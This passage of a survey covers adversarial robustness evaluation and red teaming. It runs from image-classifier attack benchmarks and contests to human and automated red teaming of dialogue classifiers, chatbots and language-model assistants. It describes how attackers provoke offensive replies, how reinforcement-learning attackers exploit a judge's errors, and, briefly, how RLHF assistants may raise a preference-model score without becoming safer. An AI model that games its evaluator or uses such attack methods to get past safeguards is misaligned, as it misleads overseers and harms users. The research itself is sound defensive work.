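| State the threat model | No experiment could contradict the claim, for example because it names no budget |
| Attack the whole defence with full knowledge of it | A standard attack does better than the one designed for this defence |
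| Raise the budget | Success stays level or falls, or some pictures survive an unlimited budget |
| Raise the number of steps | One step does better than many, or doubling the final number still raises success |
| Compare with black-box attacks and random changes | They succeed on pictures where the attack with full access fails |
| Publish the model and code | Other people measure a lower accuracy on the same model |

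Running an attack for more steps should raise its success rate at first and then make no further difference. If the success rate is still rising at the end, the designer stopped the attack too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks with full access to the model usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but a black-box attack may need over 100,000 queries.

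The cup classifier with the rounded score fails two of these checks. A larger budget doesn't help the gradient attack, because it has no direction to follow. The attack that estimates the gradient from queries succeeds, even though the attack with full access fails.

Publishing the model saves other researchers a lot of work. Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences. Independent tests were rare when Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist. They counted about one paper that re-examined older defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

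They also warned that a useless defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defences fail some of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore proposes testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. The tester turns the defended classifier into a two-class classifier, built so that every picture has an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack can't find these examples, it is too weak, and its failure on the original classifier is not evidence that the defence works.

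### A contest between independent teams

A designer has little reason to look hard for flaws in his own defence. Google Brain, a research group at Google, tried to solve this problem with a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, in which separate teams built the attacks and the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its three tracks: attacks meant to cause any wrong answer, attacks meant to cause a particular wrong class, and defences.

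The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures and then ran every defence on the altered pictures. For each batch of 100 pictures, they chose a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 brightness levels at random, and each program had 500 seconds. An attack earned a point whenever it fooled a defence, and a defence earned a point for every right answer. The ranking used averages, and the organisers computed a worst-case score afterwards:

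ranking score of a defence = average, over all attacks, of its accuracy on the altered pictures

worst-case score of a defence = its lowest accuracy against any one attack

Both scores for attacks were based on the share of pictures that fooled each defence. The final round had 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong answer, 65 meant to produce a particular class, and 107 defences. The table leaves out the attacks meant to produce a particular class, the best of which had an average score of 40.2%.

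| Entry | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning defence | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence with the best worst case (24th place) | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline defence | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Winning attack | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Attack in second place | 77.7% | 34.1% |

Averaging gives a defence credit for resisting weak attacks, which a real attacker would have no reason to use. If the defences had been ranked by their worst-case scores, the winner would have finished far below the defence that came 24th.

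The same team won all three tracks. Its defence was a network, trained on 14 kinds of attack, that removed the attacker's changes from a picture before classification, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Attackers in the contest couldn't see or query the defences, so they had to build pictures that fooled other networks and hope the same pictures would fool the defences. Kurakin and colleagues note that picture-cleaning defences have failed against attackers who know about them. The score of 95.3% therefore applies only to attackers who had never seen the defence.

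The baseline defence's developers report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that they made the model public after the first round, so other teams could attack it with full access. This knowledge of the model probably contributed to its worst-case score of 1.9%.

The results also went out of date quickly. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes a new attack that succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against the three best defences and several baselines, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest.

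### A permanent test with fixed attacks

RobustBench, the leaderboard that supplied the current figures in the previous section, has no closing date for submissions. Bunzel calls it the most widely used standard benchmark for this kind of robustness. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with full access to the model (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a black-box attack.

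Each attack runs only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed to fool the classifier, and a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. This is stricter than the contest's worst-case score. If one attack fooled a classifier on half of the pictures and another fooled it on the other half, the worst-case score would be 50%, but the robust accuracy on RobustBench would be zero.

A fixed set of attacks allows fair comparisons, but defenders can tune their models to it. It also can't include an attack designed for each new defence. RobustBench reduces the second problem by excluding defences that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each picture. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a defence that used randomness couldn't enter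 even if it worked.

For the remaining models, the organisers invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and they list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. The organisers added this warning because of a model whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, with much of the drop due to Square Attack, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

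Such large corrections seem to be rare among the best models on the list. When Croce and colleagues wrote, an additional attack lowered the AutoAttack figures for the top three CIFAR-10 models by 0.01 to 0.06 points. But the models' own designers had run that attack, so this is weaker evidence than a failed attempt by outsiders would be.

### Proofs in place of attacks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a certified defence provides a lower bound through a proof that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture.

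For the cup classifier without rounding, the proof takes one line. As the previous section showed, a budget of ε can lower its score by at most 20ε. The picture's score of 1.5 is therefore safe from falling below zero under every possible attack with a budget below

1.5 / 20 = 0.075

An exact calculation for a neural network generally takes too long. One alternative is to work out the range of values that each unit in the first layer can take within the budget, use those ranges to find the next layer's, and continue to the output. If the score for the right class stays highest throughout the final ranges, the answer is certified. The ranges are usually too wide because the method treats each unit separately. If two units always rise together and the next layer subtracts one from the other, their difference may hardly change, but the method still allows for one being at its highest while the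 other is at its lowest. It can therefore fail to certify a picture even when no attack within the budget could change its classification. Croce and colleagues note that certified figures are often well below the true robustness, especially if the designer did not train the network with the proof in mind.

Designers usually have to build the network around the method of proof, which limits the kinds of network they can use. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but reported that the best methods could certify only small perturbation budgets on ImageNet. They estimated that the robustness of the best defences without proofs was orders of magnitude higher. Unlike the certified figures, those estimates might still fall under a new attack.

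A proof also covers only the pictures for which someone has computed it and the kind of change it specifies. It shows that such changes won't alter the classifier's answer, but that answer may have been wrong to begin with.

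## Using people to find a classifier's mistakes

A person can think of a kind of picture that the classifier's designers never considered, while a gradient attack can only alter an existing picture of, say, a cup so that the classifier mislabels it. People are also better suited to attacking text, because any change to text is visible. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) note in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that even a small change to a sentence can greatly alter its meaning, which a person will notice but a weaker model may not.

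### Paying for confident errors

In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to find web pages that two classifiers got wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and the other adult content, so that companies could keep their advertisements away from such pages. Checking pages at random would have taken far too long, because less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right about 95% of the pages in each class, a checker has to read about

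1 / (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000

pages to find one hate-speech page that it missed. On the way, the checker will come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

A common shortcut is to check the pages that the classifier is least sure about. Attenberg and colleagues call the errors on those pages "known unknowns". The shortcut misses the "unknown unknowns" they wanted to find, which are errors the classifier makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) later proposed an algorithm that uses human answers to search for these confident errors. That algorithm chooses among existing inputs, whereas Attenberg and colleagues asked people to find new ones.

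Their first design paid a fixed bonus for every misclassified page. Workers had to wait minutes or hours for a human judge to confirm an error, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The next version showed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them. Attenberg and colleagues then split the job into two tasks, one for each kind of error.

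Workers' bonuses depended on the classifier's confidence. A worker earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full bonus, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right but with low confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of its pages, and the adult content classifier on 16%. On the pages that the paid workers submitted, the error rates were 27% for hate speech and just over 25% for adult content. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless.

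These percentages don't show which method takes less effort, because workers could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the figures leave out the time they spent on pages they didn't submit. The kinds of error each method found are more informative. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of the workers' finds and tested it on the rest. It did well, so the finds had patterns in common. It did badly on the errors from the random sample, which suggests that the two methods found different weaknesses. The researchers left open how best to use the finds to improve the original classifiers.

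### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Researchers working on text added the missing step of retraining the model and attacking it again. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each round went as follows:

1. A paid worker received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a statement to which that label applied.
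2. The model immediately showed the probability it gave to each label. If its answer was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. Two other people judged each statement that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.
4. Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the statements, including those that had not fooled the old one. They kept some of the verified errors for a test set.
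5. The next round began against the new model.

One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this statement as following from the passage. Two of the three people who checked the example agreed with the worker that the passage contradicts the statement.

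The first round used BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to this task. The later rounds used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger network of the same type.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
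| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The verified error rate fell by more than half after the first round, but retraining doesn't explain the whole drop, because Nie and colleagues had also switched to a stronger model and added another data set. Rounds 2 and 3 used the same type of model, so comparing them is fairer. Round 3 included news, fiction and other new sources, but on Wikipedia passages alone the rate fell much less than before, from 8.07% to 6.92%.

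The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after each addition to its training data. SNLI and MNLI are data sets for the same task, but their writers were not trying to fool a model. Random guessing would score about 33% on each of the three adversarial tests.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
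| With round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| With all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Training on a round's data raised accuracy on that round's test by up to 25 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data. The very low scores before retraining exaggerate how weak the model was, because each test contains only statements that had fooled that round's model. The verified error rate doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a new attack on the retrained model.

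Nie and colleagues checked whether the extra accuracy came only from having more data by replacing part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Accuracy on the round 2 questions they used for tuning rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, while accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

Less encouragingly, a version of RoBERTa that saw the statements but not the passages scored 46.3% on the round 2 test and 42.8% on round 3, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the full model. The passages apparently helped the full model little on these questions. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how difficult the tests were. They argued that the training data was sound, because a model trained only on that data reached 86.3% on MNLI.

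### Dynabench

In 2021, several of the same researchers turned the procedure into a public website, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). They proposed it as an alternative to fixed tests, which models were mastering within a few years or even months. Visitors and paid workers try to fool a current model, other people check the results, and the next model is trained on the data. The site opened with four tasks.

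| Task | Rounds | Examples | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues saw these rates as proof that language processing was far from solved, but warned against comparing them across tasks. The rates are also hard to compare with earlier figures. Almost all the examples in the first row come from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported an overall verified error rate of 9.52%. The two papers evidently used different denominators, perhaps because one included failed attempts that the other left out.

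The hate-speech project gives the clearest account of improvement over several rounds. It started with a model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements and retrained it after each round. The error rate fell, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that the project's attackers hadn't written.

Dynabench later accepted whole models as well as examples. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that runs submitted models in the cloud and lets users query them directly, so nobody has to rely on scores that developers report themselves. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform so that other researchers could set up their own tasks.

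### Offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues had already used repeated rounds to improve a classifier that detects offensive messages. They took their method from "Build it, break it, fix it", a strategy for writing secure programs. In an earlier version for language, teams of researchers built systems and other teams looked for faults in them. Dinan and colleagues instead had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, look for the faults, and they added the step of retraining the classifier.

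Dinan and colleagues first trained a version of BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then had to write messages that this classifier marked as safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. There were three rounds, each producing 1,000 offensive messages. From the second round on, both the original classifier and the latest one had to mark a message as safe. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to get them past a classifier. The researchers added nine safe messages from ordinary conversations for each offensive one, which gave 30,000 examples for each method.

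They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | Original classifier | After ordinary data | After three adversarial rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
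| Adversarial round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because every message in those tests had fooled it. The other two columns compare classifiers trained with the same amount of new data, and the one trained on adversarial messages did much better on all three adversarial tests.

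The retrained classifier did worse on Wikipedia comments, however, mostly because it raised more false alarms. Its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Retraining had a similar effect on spam filters, which began to block more legitimate mail. The study's own safe messages were a poor test for false alarms because they came from polite small talk, and nobody had tried to write harmless messages that looked offensive.

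The retrained classifiers were harder to fool with new attacks. A worker could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point, and the average score fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The original classifier would have let through 83% of workers' messages in round 3, while the retrained one let through 19%. The messages had also become subtler. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of offensive messages in the ordinary data but only 1.2% in round 3, where workers relied more on negation. Figurative language, such as a remark about "snakes hiding in the grass", was also more common in the adversarial data.

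In a fourth round, workers instead saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. Encouraging someone to go ahead is harmless in most conversations, but not if the person has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The average score went back up to 2.89, although workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. That classifier had improved against single messages but had never learned to use context. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies, again with nine safe ones for each. They trained new classifiers on this data but did not run another round of attacks against them. The best one had an F1 of 66.4 on this test when given the conversation and 59.0 when given only the reply.

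### Provoking a chatbot

A year later, a team that included Dinan had people attack a chatbot instead of the classifier meant to protect it. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), workers held 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and tried to provoke it into saying something offensive. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the marks. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots.

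In the study, which had no numbered rounds, workers attacked ten chatbots with different protections. The chatbots' share of offensive replies ranged from 10% to 90%, and the highest share came from one that Xu and colleagues had instructed to be hostile. Xu and colleagues then added the conversations to the training data of a safety classifier already trained on the earlier data sets, including the one by Dinan and colleagues. Its F1 scores changed as follows:

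| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Adversarial single messages | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 60.7 | 80.8 |

The classifier gained 20 points on the new kind of attack and lost one or two points on each of the older tests. Training on the earlier adversarial messages had evidently not prepared it for provocations in conversation.

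Xu and colleagues then used classifiers to screen both sides of a conversation with BlenderBot, a chatbot from the same company. When a classifier flagged a message, the chatbot changed the subject. They tested this on 180 conversations that workers had steered towards offensive replies. Human judges rated 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies safe without a classifier, 87.2% with one trained on older data and 94.4% with one also trained on the new conversations. Adding a second classifier, for sensitive topics such as politics and religion, raised the share of safe replies to 96.6%.

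Xu and colleagues also measured how the chatbot behaved in normal conversation, since a chatbot that always changed the subject would be safe but useless. It changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies with the new classifier, compared with 2.6% with the older one. People who read pairs of conversations found the version with the new classifier about as engaging as BlenderBot without any screening.

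The 94.4% probably overestimates how well the chatbot would do against new attackers. The 180 conversations came from attacks on six earlier chatbots, none of which had the new classifier. Workers who could talk to the protected chatbot would have looked for provocations it missed, and Xu and colleagues found some themselves. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot replied that it lived in the US and hated it there.

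### Pay, instructions, opponents and labels

The studies rewarded their attackers in different ways. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder and gave a bonus for fooling the model only after other people had confirmed the label. This check removed the reward for the cheating that Attenberg and colleagues ran into. Dinan and colleagues awarded points with no monetary value, and workers still found many errors. None of the studies compared payment schemes under otherwise equal conditions, so the effect of pay is unclear.

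The evidence about instructions is better. Many of Xu and colleagues' workers began by swearing at the chatbot, but existing classifiers already caught swearing. Xu and colleagues then gave new instructions, advising workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead. The odds that a worker's message was offensive fell by about 30%, and the odds that the worker marked the chatbot's reply as unsafe doubled. According to the independent checkers, however, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by only about a fifth, so a change in method can look more effective than it is when attackers judge their own success.

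Workers also provoked more unsafe replies later in a conversation and after they had done the task several times. In Dynabench's sentiment task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than those who wrote from scratch.

The errors people find depend on which classifier they attack. In their second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues picked a RoBERTa copy at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single one. Dinan and colleagues required messages to fool both the original and the latest classifier, which let them check whether retraining had made the classifier miss messages that the original caught. In rounds 2 and 3, fewer than 1% of messages fooled only the latest classifier.

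Checking the labels matters more here than in ordinary data collection, because an attacker can appear to fool a model by giving the wrong label. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. An expert later reviewed 500 verified examples from each round and found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

For offensive language, the checkers often disagree. Xu and colleagues measured the checkers' agreement on which messages were offensive at 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They acknowledged that all their workers were English speakers in the United States, and that relying on the majority's judgment can miss what offends a minority. The hate-speech project on Dynabench hired and trained its own analysts instead of using crowdworkers.

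Adversarial data is expensive to collect. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of each Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, including verification, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The price tends to rise as the model improves and more attempts to fool it fail. They argued that the data could still be worth the price if it stays useful for longer.

### Does the data help anywhere else?

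Data collected against one model may reflect that model's weaknesses more than the difficulty of the task. On the third test of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 20.4% after two rounds of training, while BERT, normally the weaker model, scored 33.4% with the same adversarial data. BERT's score was no better than guessing, but the test had not targeted it. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes an opposite case in which SWAG, a data set built with models in the loop, fooled most models when it came out, but BERT soon solved it.

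Kiela and colleagues accepted this objection and recommended attacking a mixture of different models. They admitted that even a mixture can't represent models that nobody has built yet. For the fourth round of natural language inference, they used two types of model instead of several copies of one type.

A related worry is that people who try to fool a model write unnatural text. In an earlier study of question answering, Bartolo and colleagues found that training only on adversarial questions made models worse on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds preserved or slightly improved their performance on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues (2021) then tested the effect by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a range of tests from other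 sources.

Bowman and Dahl, also in 2021, objected to using such data to measure progress. A test of one model's failures can leave out much of what the task involves, so a low score doesn't show how well a model does the task as a whole. Kiela and colleagues' answer was to keep all the earlier rounds, add good ordinary tests and report results on both. Keeping the earlier rounds also guards against cycling and forgetting, as archives of old opponents do in coevolution.

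Wallace and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had stopped after too few rounds. They collected twenty rounds of adversarial statements, along with ordinary statements, about the same small set of passages. Models trained on the adversarial statements made fewer errors on a test that experts had put together than models trained on the ordinary ones. With enough rounds, attackers may cover so many weaknesses that the data no longer depends on any one model. But a whole language task is much harder to cover than a few passages, and nobody knows how many rounds it would take.

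These results support adding adversarial data to ordinary data, but not replacing ordinary data with it. The evidence is strongest when the attackers a classifier faces in use resemble those in its training, as with offensive messages, and weakest for improving general performance. The results come from models that are now several generations old, so today's error rates could be very different.

Most of this work also depended on tasks with a fixed set of answers, where other people could confirm that the model was wrong. Kiela and colleagues noted that mistakes are harder to confirm when a model writes free text, and suggested asking people whether the output is good enough. Xu and colleagues' workers had already made such judgments, but only about whether a reply was offensive. The crowdworkers who later attacked general-purpose assistants had to judge many kinds of harm.

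## Moving the method to language models

In May 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a post called "Red teams" that applied the term to adversarial training. He was concerned with models that behave well on ordinary inputs but might do something catastrophic on a rare one. A red team would search for such inputs, and the developers would retrain the model on the ones the team found before the next search.

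Christiano argued that this process ends if a model without catastrophic errors exists and the training method can learn it. A simple example, not his, shows why. Suppose the developers have a million candidate models, each of which labels any proposed action safe or catastrophic, and at least one of them is always right. The developers follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the red team finds an error, the developers discard the candidates that made it, which are at least half of those remaining. Twenty halvings reduce a million to about one, so the red team can find at most 20 errors.

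He also raised two objections to his own proposal. The first was that some dangerous inputs may be too hard to synthesise. For example, a model that approves payments might misbehave only when given a genuine bank signature, and a red team that can't forge one would never discover this. The second was that retraining had not stopped adversarial examples from fooling image classifiers.

Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) brought red teaming and adversarial machine learning together in a policy report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They listed adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and urged AI researchers to adopt practices from computer security, including red teaming. The report covers only intentional harm, while Christiano's argument also applies to dangerous inputs that arise by accident.

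Some of the same people worked on the first large studies of language models. Christiano proposed the project that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2018 report, also co-wrote *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The methods owed at least as much to the studies in which crowdworkers attacked dialogue-safety classifiers and chatbots. Ganguli and colleagues name Xu and colleagues' study as one of the two closest to their own, and Ziegler and colleagues say their approach most resembles Dinan and colleagues'.

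### What changes when the model writes text

A program can count a classifier's errors because each test input is labeled with the right class. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can answer the same question in more acceptable ways than any list could cover.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how small a change to a text is. Adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Red teams therefore often write inputs from scratch instead of altering existing text within a perturbation budget. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) required only that inputs be well-formed language, because ordinary users are unlikely to type the meaningless strings that gradient searches often produce.

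The red team also needs a judge, a person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Write x for the input, y for the model's answer and r(x, y) for the judge's score, which is higher for more harmful answers. The red team's problem is then

maximise over x: average of r(x, y) over the answers the model gives to x

The average is needed because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a question gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, someone who asks it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed.

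### When the judge is wrong

An invented example shows how much the judge matters. A red team collects 10,000 answers, of which 1% are bad. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged answers, or 31%, are really bad. A report that simply counted flags would give a failure rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true one. If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the figure:

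true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false-alarm rate) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

This correction is sensitive to small errors when failures are rare. A tester who believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 2% would estimate a failure rate of 0.43%.

False alarms can also hide an improvement. Suppose the blue team halves the number of bad answers, from 100 to 50. The judge now flags 45 of them and 199 of the 9,950 good answers. The total of 244 flags is only 15% lower than before.

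People can remove the false alarms by reading the 288 flagged answers, but they would have to read the other 9,712 to find the ten bad answers that the judge missed. Ten random misses would do little harm to the test, but if the judge consistently misses one kind of failure, the red team never learns about it. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold so that it misses fewer bad answers. This produces more false alarms, so they also suggest having people or other classifiers check the flagged answers.

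The judge's errors matter more when a program uses the judge's score to improve its attacks. In the example, 198 of the 288 rewards would go to attacks that had produced good answers. A search that keeps whatever scores well may learn to cause false alarms, much as an evolved attacker may exploit mistakes in a simulator.

### One model writes the questions

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used a language model as the red team. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Gopher also wrote the questions, under different instructions. A smaller version of Gopher, which they had trained on the conversations collected by Xu and colleagues, classified the replies as offensive or not.

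They first had Gopher continue a list of questions that one person might ask another, until it had produced half a million different ones. The judge classified 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. If this judge had the same error rates as the invented one, about 9,800 of those would be false alarms. Its real error rates may have been quite different, but the calculation shows why a count of flags needs checking.

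Perez and colleagues then tried three ways to make the questions more effective. They showed Gopher examples of questions that had worked, trained it on such questions, and used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. The reward was

−log(1 − r)

where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A probability of 0.5 earns 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 earns 4.6, so the attacker gains most from replies that the judge is sure about. A penalty discouraged the attacker from moving too far from the model it started as.

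With the weakest penalty, over 40% of questions drew a reply that the judge classified as offensive. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept using one successful theme. A blue team might prevent most of those failures with a single repair, so the high success rate is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the chatbot had. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as the opening questions people had written for Xu and colleagues.

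The human and automated attacks also found different failures. About 36% of the questions people wrote were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the automated methods. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies in the automated test, 37 did not occur in the human data set.

A simple program can detect some failures. Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the training text, and found them in 1,709 replies. In another test, they generated questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies included a phone number. A program finds such strings reliably, but it can't determine whether they are harmful. Some of the phone numbers belonged to real helplines, and the chatbot gave some of these in the right context and others in the wrong one.

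Other failures appear only across many answers. Perez and colleagues put the names of different groups of people into the same questions and compared how often the replies were offensive. A difference between groups can be a failure even if a judge would accept each reply on its own.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" proposed repairing the chatbot by blocking certain phrases and removing text from its training data, such as a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times. The paper called this work "blue teaming" and suggested training the attacking and defending models together. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot, so the study shows that automated search can find failures, but not that using those failures to repair a model makes it safer.

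### Crowdworkers against four types of assistant

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used the failures their red team found to build defences, and they attacked the defended models too. They defined red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. This definition includes the blue team's work, and the term also has other senses today.

Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers carry out 38,961 attacks. Each attack was an open-ended conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make an assistant behave badly. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure, and it produced pairs of replies labeled by which was worse. The researchers used the pairs from one of the assistants to train a preference model that could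 score any reply for harmlessness.

They tested four types of assistant, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights). The workers didn't know which one they were attacking. The last column summarises the preference model's scores.

| Assistant | Protection | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only a sample conversation to set the format | No clear trend |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear trend |
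| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 replies and keeps the two that the preference model rates least harmful | No clear trend |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training that rewards replies the preference model rates highly | Harder to attack as size grows |

The prompted assistant was no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same sample conversations had reduced toxic replies in their earlier tests with fixed inputs. They suggested that those inputs were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. Rejection sampling gave the best overall protection, although the model trained with reinforcement learning matched its score at the largest size. Part of rejection sampling's success seems to have come from evasive replies, which are harmless but don't help the user.

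The improvement with size in the last row may partly reflect larger assistants getting better at raising the score rather than becoming safer. Reinforcement learning had trained those assistants to raise the preference model's score, and the same kind of score then measured how harmless they were. The workers' own ratings of their success, which don't have this problem, showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types.

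Those ratings are also uncertain because people often disagreed about how successful an attack had been. Three other people reviewed and rated 1,000 of the conversations. When the attacker's rating was included, agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure. They also doubted that the crowdworkers knew enough to tell whether answers to some requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons or drugs, were dangerous. If they didn't, a fluent but useless answer could count as a successful attack.

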